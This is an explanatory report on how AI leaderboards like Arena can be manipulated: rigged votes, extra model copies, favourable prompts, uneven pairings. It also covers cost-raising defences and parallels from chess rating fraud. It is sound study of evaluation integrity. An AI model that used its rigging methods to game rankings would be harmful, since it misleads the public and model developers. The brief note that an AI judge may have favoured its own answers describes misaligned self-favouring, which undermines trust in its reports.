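The attacker had to enter about 65 battles for each vote, because the target seldom appeared. At one battle a minute, day and night, 206,000 battles would take 143 days, so an attacker would need an automated program or many helpers.

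### How a vote between B and C moves A

The attacker in that simulation did nothing in more than 98% of battles. Those battles could have been useful too, because Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together. In an invented example, A and B have never met, but each has played 100 battles against C:

| | Honest votes | After five dishonest votes for C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
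| B against C | 52 to 48 | 52 to 53 |
| Resulting order | B leads A and C by 14 points | A and C lead B by 3 points |

C did better against B. Since A is as good as C, A now looks better than B too and has overtaken it without receiving any new votes.

On a real leaderboard, A and B would also have met each other and many other models, so five votes would have less effect. If all the models are about equally strong and have met equally often, one vote for C over B lowers B's score slightly, raises C's by the same amount and leaves A's unchanged. That closes A's gap to B half as much as a vote for A over B, which also raises A's score. A vote for A over some fourth model would close the gap by the same amount as the vote for C over B.

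An attacker can therefore use B's battles as well as A's. If ten rivals rank just above the target, there are roughly eleven times as many battles in which a vote could help the target pass at least one of them.

Min and colleagues tested this on a similar set of about 1.7 million votes and 129 models. When the attacker cast 20,000 votes and knew which models were in each battle, the target model rose an average of 4 places if the attacker rigged only its battles, and about 10 if the attacker rigged every battle. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model climbed 15 places after about 27,000 rigged votes, but only one place after the same number of ordinary votes.

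The method raised the target by 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared in the new battles. The target started in 92nd place, so these gains were in the middle of the table. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

The researchers also ran a smaller test, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, in which the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. The target models rose about 5 places on average if the attacker had the old voting records, and about 3 if the attacker had only the public scores.

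Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 dishonest votes to a newer set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Their most effective method calculated which vote in each battle would help the target model more. Models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Rises of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or 2% of the total.

They also tried a much simpler rule of voting for the target whenever it appeared and for the worse model in every other battle. Strong rivals then lost points to weak ones, which narrowed the gaps between their scores and made it easier for the target to pass them. Targets rose by as many as 15 places. Fifteen different targets reached the top five under this rule, compared with eight under the more elaborate method. But the main results assumed that the attacker could identify the models, and someone who votes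 for the worse answer in almost every battle would be fairly easy to spot.

The models that rose furthest generally had several rivals within 50 points above them. A few extra points are enough to pass a group of closely matched models, but may not close a large gap to the next one.

### Does a larger leaderboard protect itself?

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their tests on datasets ranging from a quarter to twice the original size. Rigging the same percentage of votes moved models by about the same number of places, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to dataset size.

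If this held for Arena's main text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, a rise of two or three places could take about 185,000 dishonest votes. That estimate is probably too high for a new model, because the main leaderboard's votes are spread over far more models than the dataset's, and a recent release may have only about 5,000. By the 347/N rule, a model with 5,000 votes needs about 14 extra wins to gain each point. Moving a long-established model would be much harder.

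Arena's smaller leaderboards are less protected against dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues describe their dataset as similar in size to the coding and web search leaderboards, where an attack on the scale they simulated would be more realistic.

### When three votes decide first place

Some studies give much smaller numbers because they ask a different question. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the fewest results that would have to change for someone else to come first. They could reverse results, delete them or add new ones, up to 5% of the total. They applied this to seven datasets, two of them from sport:

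| Dataset | Results | Reversed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | Over 5% |
| MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on AI answers | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | Over 5% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
| Ten tennis players | 278 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Reversing a result has the largest effect because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. In the text data, three reversed votes out of 57,477 were enough to change the leader.

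Fewer than five deletions may be enough. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed first place by removing two of 57,477 ratings. Both teams estimated which votes mattered most instead of trying every combination, so the true minimum could be lower in each case.

These results show that first place was nearly a tie. With 57,477 votes, each comparing two of the 64 models, the average model had about 1,800 votes, which gives its rating a standard error of about 8 points. Chance could easily have decided which of two closely matched models came first.

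Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They looked for vote changes that would put the lower of two neighbouring models so far ahead that the models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply swapping the two. In the text data, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but giving the lower one a clear lead took 12 reversals. Changing 30 randomly chosen votes left the overall order nearly the same.

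An outside attacker can't do most of what the researchers did. They examined every recorded vote and picked the few with the greatest influence, and only someone with access to Arena's database could delete or reverse those votes. An ordinary user can add votes, but can't request the anonymous pairing that would have the greatest effect. This study's result with nine well-chosen added votes is therefore consistent with Huang and colleagues needing hundreds.

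The study does include a closer comparison, in which an attacker saw battles one at a time and could skip them or decide their results. The researchers' method needed about 74 changes on average to move a chosen model across a particular rank, compared with about 92 for a version of Min and colleagues' method. The attacker knew which models were playing, and the datasets were much smaller than Arena's main table.

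### Raising the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site, and a way of detecting suspicious users. By the time the paper appeared in 2025, it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

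The researchers judged each defence by how much it adds to an attacker's costs, using this formula:

cost = (N / m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of preparation

Here N is the number of actions, such as entering a battle, and m is the number each account can carry out before the attacker needs another. Rounding N / m up to a whole number gives the number of accounts needed. Preparation means building the program that recognises the target, which the researchers priced at $440. Without defences, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing, so the attack would cost little more than $440.

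The table applies the formula to the 45,000 battles that moved the second-placed model to first. The prices of $1 for an account and 1 cent for a CAPTCHA are invented. The last price, $2.20, is the researchers' estimate of the cost of preparing for one new question.

| Defence | What the attacker must pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preparation only | $440 |
| Login, with 100 battles per account | 450 accounts | $450 extra |
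| Login, with 10 battles per account | 4,500 accounts | $4,500 extra |
| A CAPTCHA for every battle | 45,000 CAPTCHAs | $450 extra |
| Refusing repeated questions | Preparation for 45,000 questions | $99,000 in total |

Logins and rate limits have to be used together. An attacker needs only one account if there is no rate limit, and can open as many as necessary if accounts are free. A very low limit would also shut out honest users who vote a lot. Huang and colleagues suggested basing the limit on typical use of the site, such as the median. They also warned that people may ask different questions once they have to log in.

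Refusing repeated questions appears to be by far the strongest defence in the table, but the $99,000 estimate assumes that the attacker must prepare separately for each question. Min and colleagues found that their program still worked on many questions it hadn't seen in training, so the true cost could be far lower.

### Spotting unusual voters

Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues proposed a test that takes the probability of an ordinary voter making each of a user's choices and multiplies these probabilities together. The test then simulates many ordinary voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a record at least as improbable as the user's.

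This test catches crude attacks, but at the 1% threshold it will also flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters. Some of them will have unusual taste, and throwing out their votes would push the ranking towards conventional opinion.

The test is much weaker against an attacker whose other votes look ordinary. Arena could make such an attacker easier to catch by adding small random errors to the scores it publishes, so that outsiders wouldn't know exactly what ordinary voters prefer. But this would make the leaderboard less accurate for every reader.

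A voter who waits for one model and skips nearly every other battle is easier to notice. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspended users who responded the same way many times in a row, counting not voting as a response. Even when the rule allowed 100 identical responses in a row before a suspension, it removed about 80% of the gain from this kind of attack. Fleisig and colleagues similarly recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting.

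Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted the existing scores. If the stronger model had an expected score above 0.7, their strictest filter discarded any vote for the weaker one. Rigging every battle still raised the target by 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The filter would also badly distort honest results. A model with an expected score of 0.3 should win 30 of 100 battles, but the filter would delete all 30 wins. If Arena had underrated a model early on, the score would be hard to correct.

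None of these defences would stop a rich attacker who paid many real people to cast a few false votes each. Huang and colleagues accept this and aim to make attacks expensive instead. The expense will deter attackers only if it exceeds what a higher rank is worth to them.

### Money on the result

Besides bringing publicity, Arena's rankings can decide bets. On Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, users could bet on which company would have the top model at noon, New York time, on 31 March 2025. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* shows that 2,210 people traded $936,000 on the contract for Google. The winner was the company whose model had the highest Arena score without style control, with ties broken alphabetically by company name. A one-point lead would have been enough to win, even though it is far too small to be statistically significant.

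These markets were still running in November 2026, when DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put total trading on two of them at about $1.95 million. One person could win much less than that, because trading volume counts a contract again each time it is resold. Even so, an attack costing a few thousand dollars could pay for itself if the top two companies were close. Traders didn't think they were close that month, and gave Google a 97% chance. Google had three models near the top, so an attacker betting on another company would have had to get that company's model above all three.

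Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of vote rigging on a live AI leaderboard. The studies of dishonest voting all used old votes or simulations to measure changes in rank, and Fleisig and colleagues say they avoided the live rankings for ethical reasons. Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because careful rigging would look much like ordinary voting and outsiders can't inspect most of the records.

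One person claimed in a forum post, later taken down, to have rigged Arena votes and made money on two betting markets. Readers estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Someone on Arena's side replied that a simple script would not get past its protections, and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. Sceptical readers pointed out that the reply didn't say whether Arena had found and blocked this person's votes. The profit is weak evidence of rigging, since someone could also win by simply betting on the right company, but Arena could have checked its own records for the votes.

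## Can the choice of opponents and prompts change the order of models?

A model can rise on Arena without any false votes, because its score also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard and what people ask them. Providers can't choose their models' opponents the way Nakamura could by choosing his tournaments, but they can enter more models. Anyone can ask more questions of one kind, and Arena decides how often each pair of models meets. Each of these choices can reverse the order of two models even if voters' opinion of those two stays the same.

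### How a third model reverses the order of two others

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked lower. Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer B to A. With only these two candidates, B wins by 52 points to 48. Then C joins, and every voter ranks C directly below A. A's 48 supporters now rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other 52 voters rank them B, A, C. A wins with 148 points to B's 104 and C's 48, although 52 voters still prefer B to A.

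Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks competitors in the same order as the Borda count if every pair meets equally often. Here, a model's Borda count is its average win rate against all the others. The orders match because the fit makes each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. When every pair has met equally often, a model with a higher fitted strength has a higher predicted total, and so a higher average win rate.

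An invented example with three AI models shows the effect:

| | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 48% | 52% |
| Against C | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 59% | 56% |

Without C, B leads A by 14 points. With C in the table, A leads B by 14 points.

If votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, C would make no difference to the order of A and B. A model 14 points better than A should beat C about 72% of the time, but B does so only 60% of the time, perhaps because C is good at a kind of question that B answers badly. A gains from C's presence because it scores more against C than its rating predicts, much as grandmasters did against amateurs under the 400-point rule.

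### Entering models that hurt a rival

In strategic nomination, someone enters other models in order to change the position of a chosen one. In the example, A's owner would want more copies of C:

| Copies of C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 52% | B, by 14 points |
| 1 | 59% | 56% | A, by 14 points |
| 2 | 63% | 57% | A, by 29 points |
| 10 | 68% | 59% | A, by 60 points |

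Fleisig and colleagues tested this on their set of about 100,000 Arena votes. For each of the 55 models, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of that other model. One model rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places.

The gains would probably be smaller on the live site. Each simulated copy repeated the original model's recorded battles, including the lucky wins, whereas real copies would each collect their own votes. The average pair of models had met only about 70 times, so chance alone could easily shift a win rate by 6 percentage points. The ten copies also made up 15% of the enlarged table, but they would make up only about 2% of Arena's main text table. Collecting more votes is no protection, however, since ten copies moved models slightly further when Fleisig and colleagues enlarged the dataset.

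A company that wanted to do this would need a suitable model to copy. It could use an open-weight model or one of its own weaker models, but not a rival's closed model.

Companies already release families of related models for ordinary reasons, and these families may also shift the rankings. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family at a time and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Including or leaving out a family could move a model by one to four places. The Claude family had the largest effect, probably because its strongest model had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Two models ranked two places higher when other models from their own family were included.

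Removing a family also removes many votes, which alone can change a close ranking. For comparison, the researchers removed equal numbers of random battles. The loss of votes explained some of the movement but not all of it. For 38% of the models, adding or removing one other model had a larger effect than random removals did. The researchers ran only five random trials for each comparison, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

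### Giving less weight to weak models' wins

The simplest defence is to stop companies from entering many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also propose changing the formula, based on a variant of the Borda count that gives a candidate 1/r points for being ranked r-th by a voter. Ranking a candidate last instead of second-last then makes little difference to its score. Nauru uses this variant in its elections, while Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections. Political scientists cited in the paper found that strategic voting and strategic nomination worked in Kiribati but seemed far less effective in Nauru.

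Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so the method needs adapting. The researchers first rank the models by how many others each one beats head to head. They then multiply every win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank r:

w = (1 − β) + β / r

If β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. If β is 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts as 1 and a win by the 20th counts as 0.29. In the example, C hurt B by winning 40% of their battles, and these wins would count for less because C is last.

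| β | Largest gain from nomination, in places | Average of the models' best gains | Agreement with the usual order (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks safer, since it lowers both gains and changes the usual order less.

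This method, called harmonic weighting, distorts the gaps between the top models. With β at 0.75, a win by the second-ranked model counts as only 0.625 of a win. If the top two models meet 100 times and the first wins 52, the formula treats the result as 52 wins to 30, and a 14-point lead becomes 96 points. Scores would no longer predict how often one model beats another. A few votes that swapped the two models in the initial ranking would also give the other model a large lead. The researchers leave the effect on other kinds of manipulation to future work.

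### Asking the questions that suit a model

Strategic prompting means asking many questions of a kind that a chosen model answers best. The voter can vote honestly and doesn't have to recognise any model, which removes the main difficulty of vote rigging.

Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 battles, but wins 80% of battles in Hungarian. Another 1,000 Hungarian battles would raise its overall win rate to 52.7% and its rating by about 19 points. But Arena picks the pairings, so if the model appeared in one battle in fifty, someone would have to ask about 50,000 Hungarian questions to produce those 1,000 battles.

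Fleisig and colleagues simulated the effect of prompt choice by finding each model's best language and adding up to 10,000 more battles in it. Models rose by as many as 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian, a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd with Croatian, and a Microsoft model from 46th to 32nd with Scots. Even 500 extra battles moved some models.

These results are weak evidence that the models were better in those languages. The added battles were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. With so few, some model will do well by luck, and copying its wins hundreds of times then gives it a high rank. The study's analysis fits this explanation, because models rose further when their best language had fewer battles. New questions in Scots might produce much less favourable results.

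A second test is more convincing. The researchers grouped questions by whether they called for creativity, mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. Most of these groups should be much larger than the Scots one, yet models still rose by up to 14 places. A sudden increase in mathematics questions would also be harder to notice than a sudden increase in questions in Scots.

When the researchers combined the two methods, adding ten copies of a helpful model and then more battles in the best language, one model rose 45 places. This was an extreme case, since only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

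The mix of questions also changes when nobody is trying to influence it. Singh and colleagues found that the share of questions in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. The Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that was good at Russian would have gained from this shift even if voters' judgments of its Russian answers had not changed.

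### Weighting groups of questions evenly

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting by sorting questions into groups, such as languages, and giving each group the same total weight. Ten thousand extra questions in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian results more precise without increasing their share of the score.

However, equal weights would give a rare language as much influence as English. With 40 languages, each would count for 2.5% of the score, so an attacker could pick a language with only 20 honest battles and outvote them with few votes. Fixed weights based on how many people use each language would avoid most of this problem, although someone would have to choose them. The groups also have to match the attacker's method, since weighting languages evenly does nothing against an attacker who submits many mathematics questions.

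The paper's appendix outlines a formula that needs no fixed groups. It measures how similar two questions and their answers are, and gives each additional similar battle less effect. The researchers haven't tested it on votes.

Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of votes it keeps for the most frequent questions, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to its changelog. The cap stops someone from pasting in one favourable question thousands of times, but not from writing new questions of the same kind.

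### A rating that ignores repeated questions

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that any rating based on average results has this weakness, and that it also affects how companies develop their models. In a simulation, each new model improved in whatever way would raise its Elo rating most. If one skill was more common in the questions, models kept improving at that skill and neglected the others.

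The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to rate models through a game with three players:

- The "king" chooses a model and gets more points the more clearly its answer wins.
- The "rebel" chooses a model to oppose it and gets the opposite result, with a penalty for choosing the same model.
- The prompt player chooses a question and gets more points the more clearly it separates the two answers.

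They look for a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which players may choose at random among several options. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always choosing that model. An extra copy of a question gives the prompt player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the ratings.

A game can have many equilibria. A standard way of choosing one is to take the equilibrium in which players spread their choices as evenly as possible, but this again gives duplicated questions extra weight. If there is one copy of question X and three of question Y, an even spread gives Y three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure of evenness that treats identical options as one.

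The researchers tested the method on 17 models and the 500 questions of ArenaHard. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first under both Elo and the new ratings. The researchers then added copies of questions on which it did badly. With 250 copies, it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but even with 500 it was still first under the new ratings. A real attacker would be more likely to add questions that are similar but not identical. Such questions do affect the new ratings, but the researchers found that the rankings deteriorated gradually.

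Gemini 1.5 Pro itself chose the winners. The researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment shows how repetition affects the ratings but not which model was best.

The method would also be hard to use on Arena. It requires a result for every pair of models on every question, which took about 544,000 judgements in the experiment. Arena's main table has 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs, and each question normally goes to just one pair.

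There is also a good argument for counting repeated questions. If thousands of people want help with emails and one person wants a Scots poem, a model that writes better emails is more useful to the public. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, in which a popular opinion should count for more. Their ratings depend heavily on a few questions that separate the best models, and these may not be the ones most people ask.

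### How often Arena shows each model

Like users and providers, Arena can change the order of models, through its choice of pairings. Singh and colleagues estimated how often each model appeared, using battles that their script collected in early 2025. The highest share of battles that a single model reached in one day was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. An even draw among 100 models would put each one in 2% of battles.

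These figures are peaks, so they overstate the usual rates. The script entered only about 150 battles a day, so the margin of error around 34% is about 8 percentage points, and the highest day is likely to be one when chance raised the rate. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference between companies.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. In its policy, it also says that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets each model's chance of being shown, because it reweights the votes.

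Without reweighting, an uneven draw could change the order. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, explain that if votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, different ways of drawing the pairs can produce different rankings even with unlimited votes. Take the earlier example again, with the same win rates but a different number of battles between A and B:

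| Battles, A–B / A–C / B–C | Leader without reweighting | Leader with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | A, by 14 points | A, by 14 points |
| 900 / 100 / 100 | B, by 10 points | A, by 14 points |

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes the remedy, which is to divide the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. In the second row, each vote between A and B then counts one ninth as much as the others, which gives the same result as an even draw. Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025.

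Arena's reply is therefore correct about uneven pairings, provided every pair has some chance of meeting. Weighting the votes cannot make up for battles that never took place, such as those between a model Arena retired last year and this month's models. For such pairs, the ranking still relies on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

Reweighting also doesn't correct the mix of questions or the list of models. If a company enters ten copies of C, an even draw over all pairs includes C ten more times. Reweighting may even make nomination easier, because a copy with 1,000 votes then has about as much influence on the ranking as an established model with 80,000.

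A score can also be unbiased but imprecise. If one pair has met 10 times and another 1,000 times, each vote on the first pair counts 100 times as much, and so does any luck or dishonesty in it. Arena acknowledged that the new weights widened its confidence intervals and would produce more ties. Sargent and colleagues found intervals so wide on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 that the first-placed model could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 29th.

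Singh and colleagues want Arena to return to a rule from the founding paper that chooses pairs of models according to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval. If two equally unpredictable pairs had 100 and 10,000 votes, the rule would choose the first about 1,000 times as often. This would make better use of votes and wouldn't favour large companies, but users would see the best models less often and might stop visiting.

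Sargent and colleagues propose using an AI judge's predictions to narrow the intervals and human votes to correct the judge's errors. They prove that a leaderboard needs fewer random pairings when the judge is better. But unless the judge is perfect, the leaderboard must still draw some pairs at random.

### Battles that begin in ordinary chats

In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from single-model chats that it had converted into battles, which changed the mix of questions as well as the pairings. Users can skip the vote, and votes count only when users pick one answer over the other.

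The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals. But Arena noted that these battles come with an existing conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, more coding and more detailed instructions. Models that are good at such requests probably gained points, even though neither the models nor the voters' standards had changed.

These votes also carry a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the company that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both on its text, image-question, search and document leaderboards by adding two terms to the fit. In simplified form, the chance that the left-hand model wins becomes

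P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_left − s_right + αd + δ(o_left − o_right)))

Here d is 1 for a battle that began as a chat with one model and 0 for any other, and o is 1 if the model comes from the same company as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates α and δ from the votes, together with the models' strengths. Suppose a model won 53% of battles in chats begun by its own company's models, which is normally a lead of 21 points. If δ were worth 20 points, that result would count as a lead of only 1 point.

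The bias towards the left would mostly cancel out anyway if Arena placed the two answers at random. The other bias would not, because it would most benefit the companies whose models people choose most often for ordinary chats. Some of this advantage may reflect real preference, since a person who chooses Claude for a chat may like how Claude writes. Arena's correction keeps a company from getting a higher score just by having many such users. But it uses one average for all companies, so a company with unusually loyal users would keep part of the advantage.

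## Who enforces the rules, and which safeguards from games carry over?

Arena writes the rules for its leaderboards, collects the votes, decides which of them count and publishes the scores. In chess, by contrast, organisers run the tournaments, arbiters supervise the games, national federations report the results, and FIDE calculates the ratings and punishes offenders. Online games are more like Arena, since one publisher usually does all of these jobs.

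### How FIDE checks events and punishes players

A national federation must register a tournament with FIDE before play starts and send in the results afterwards. Under FIDE's regulations for 2022 (FIDE, 2021), the chairman of its Qualification Commission, which oversees ratings, may refuse to register an event. The commission also checks the results file before it approves an event for rating. FIDE tells organisers that it won't approve a tournament if this file is missing or if the tournament is more than about 100 days old.

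These checks catch missing and late results more easily than invented ones. To catch invented results, FIDE relies on the rating officer in each federation. FIDE's *PDC Capacity Building Series 4 Rating Officer* (2024) includes a letter asking these officers for help, because some people had misreported results to assist certain players and others had organised whole tournaments to manipulate ratings. A rating officer may know the local players and organisers well enough to notice such manipulation. But Alexandru Crișan was president of his own federation, so an honest rating officer there would have had to report a superior.

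FIDE can also punish players, but it rarely does so for manipulating ratings. Its August 2025 ruling against Li Haoyu was probably its first for sandbagging, according to *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging*. A year earlier, Li had lost 13 games in a row at two tournaments in China, and his rating had fallen by 138 points to 1979. It had been 2372 in August 2023.

If Li's K-factor was 20, losing 138 points over 13 games means his expected score was about 0.53 per game. If a player with that expected score normally loses 40% of such games, the chance of losing all 13 is 0.4¹³, or about 1 in 150,000. This assumes Li was in his usual form, but his rating had already dropped about 255 points in the year before these tournaments. Illness or a loss of interest could explain a long decline as well as cheating could.

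One panel member, Khaled Arfa, dissented over whether the evidence met the required standard of "comfortable satisfaction", which is stricter than the "more likely than not" of civil courts but less strict than the standard in criminal courts. Rediff (2025) reports that FIDE's decision named no tournament for weaker players that Li had entered after his losses. His results strongly suggested that something was wrong, but they could not establish his motive.

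Physical evidence makes a cheating case much easier to prove. In October 2024 officials at the Spanish team championship found a phone in a toilet and linked it to the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko. He appealed against his punishment for cheating, and FIDE's Fair Play Commission appealed for a heavier one. The commission won, and FIDE announced that Shevchenko would lose his grandmaster title and be banned for three years, with one year suspended.

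### Statistical detection and false accusations

If investigators have no phone or witness as evidence of cheating, they can compare a player's moves with a chess engine's, as researchers do when they look for rating inflation. The investigators estimate how often an honest player with the same rating would choose the engine's move, then calculate how many standard deviations above that estimate the suspect's rate is. This number is called a z-score.

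In an invented example, a player faces 250 positions and is expected to match the engine's move in 55% of them, or 137.5. The standard deviation is √(250 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.9. If the player matches the engine 165 times, the z-score is 3.5. An honest player would match it that often by chance in only about one in 4,000 sets of 250 positions.

Even a test this strict will flag some honest players when a federation tests many people. Suppose it tests 100,000 players, of whom 100 are cheating, and the test catches half the cheats. It will flag 50 cheats and about 24 honest players, so about a third of the people it flags will be innocent. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest players but miss more cheats.

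The test also depends on an accurate rating. A junior from an isolated pool whose FIDE rating is too low will match the engine's moves more often than expected for that rating, and so may look suspicious. Federations that correct deflated ratings therefore also make cheating tests fairer.

Picking out a streak after the games are over causes further errors. A player who wins 90% of games has less than a 1% chance of winning any particular 45 in a row, but over 10,000 online games should have about nine winning streaks at least that long. In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. Nakamura had played tens of thousands of games on the site, mostly as a strong favourite, so he could be expected to have an impressive run at some point.

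Kramnik went on to accuse many other players. According to World Chess, FIDE's ethics commission found a sustained pattern of public accusations against several grandmasters, including David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, who died in October 2025. Both men had spoken publicly about the distress the accusations caused them. No chess body had found that either of them cheated.

In July 2026, FIDE announced that it had banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community (FIDE, 2026). He could appeal. Kramnik said FIDE was punishing him for raising legitimate concerns and bringing statistics into the debate. His complaint has some merit in general, since players who fear a ban may keep well-founded suspicions to themselves. But a player can send evidence to the Fair Play Commission without publicly naming the suspect.

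FIDE's process was slow. Its *Decision, Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that a three-member panel, chaired by Arfa, convened in November 2025, when some of the accusations were already more than a year old.

### Publishers and the South Korean law

Publishers act faster and on a larger scale, as when Valve banned 90,000 smurf accounts in *Dota 2*. They hold the login records and game data, and can close an account without a hearing. Their errors can also affect many players. In 2010, Valve's anti-cheat system wrongly banned about 12,000 *Modern Warfare 2* players because an update had changed a game file in a way that looked like cheating. Valve lifted the bans and gave each player a free game.

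A publisher can ban an account that a booster has used, but the booster can move on to the next customer. South Korea therefore made commercial boosting a crime, under a law that took effect in June 2019. The law covers anyone who runs a business that obtains scores or ranks for other players in ways the game's operator has not approved, or that arranges this service. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, then about $17,000.

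The law applies to people who boost as a business, so it doesn't cover someone who helps a friend for free. It penalizes the booster rather than the customer, and the police can't easily reach boosters who work from abroad. A similar law for AI leaderboards could cover people who sell votes, but it would do little about a company that tests 27 versions of its own model, because Arena's rules allow that.

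### Arena's customers are also its competitors

Arena was a university project for its first two years and is now a large business. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised the money on 8 October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 and sells to companies, developers and the labs that build models. Customers get samples of user feedback, guaranteed delivery times and detailed analyses of how a model performs with Arena's users.

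In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million, or about $8 million a month. Sales had more than tripled since December, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Customers pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use, rather than a fixed subscription, according to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses.

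If labs pay for tests of unreleased models, Arena earns more when they test more versions. Limiting each company to three tests at a time, as Singh and colleagues suggested, would make the leaderboard fairer but could reduce that income.

Some of Arena's owners also have a financial interest in which models rank first. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, two venture capital firms, led the October round. Lightspeed had led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Investing in several AI companies is normal for such firms, and nothing suggests that either has tried to influence a ranking.

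Arena has, in a sense, competed on its own leaderboard. Its researchers trained image models on 5 million of its votes, and in October 2026 Arena reported that their version of FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight model from another company, had reached second place on its live image-generation leaderboard. The work shows how useful the votes are to anyone who has enough of them. The organisation judging the contest can therefore build a strong entrant from data that most other entrants don't have. The current policy admits only "first-party foundation models" to the public tables, which should keep Arena's retrained versions of other companies' models off them.

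### The case for Arena's neutrality

When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not their owners were customers, and to keep the leaderboard free. It also promised to reserve a sizeable share of its battles for public and open-source models, keep publishing important datasets, and offer flexible prices to non-profits. Providers don't have to pay for a place on the leaderboard.

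Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be fair. Labs pay for its evaluations because other people trust its rankings, and a proven case of favouritism could destroy that trust. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes neutrality as practically the product Arena sells. Sacra still thinks the paid work looks like a conflict of interest, even if the scoring is sound, and expects Arena to separate that work from the leaderboard more clearly.

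The critics' best evidence is about unequal access. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies tested many more private versions, appeared in more battles and received more data. Cohere's researchers had noticed in 2024 that their model Aya Expanse seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. Willison quotes them recalling that they asked the organisers about this in November and learned that some providers were testing several versions privately. They believe their questions helped prompt a public statement of Arena's testing policy the following month.

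All of this happened before Arena had a paid service, so payments for that service can't explain it. Nobody has shown that paying Arena changed a customer's score, but the new business does give Arena a reason to leave the old inequalities in place.

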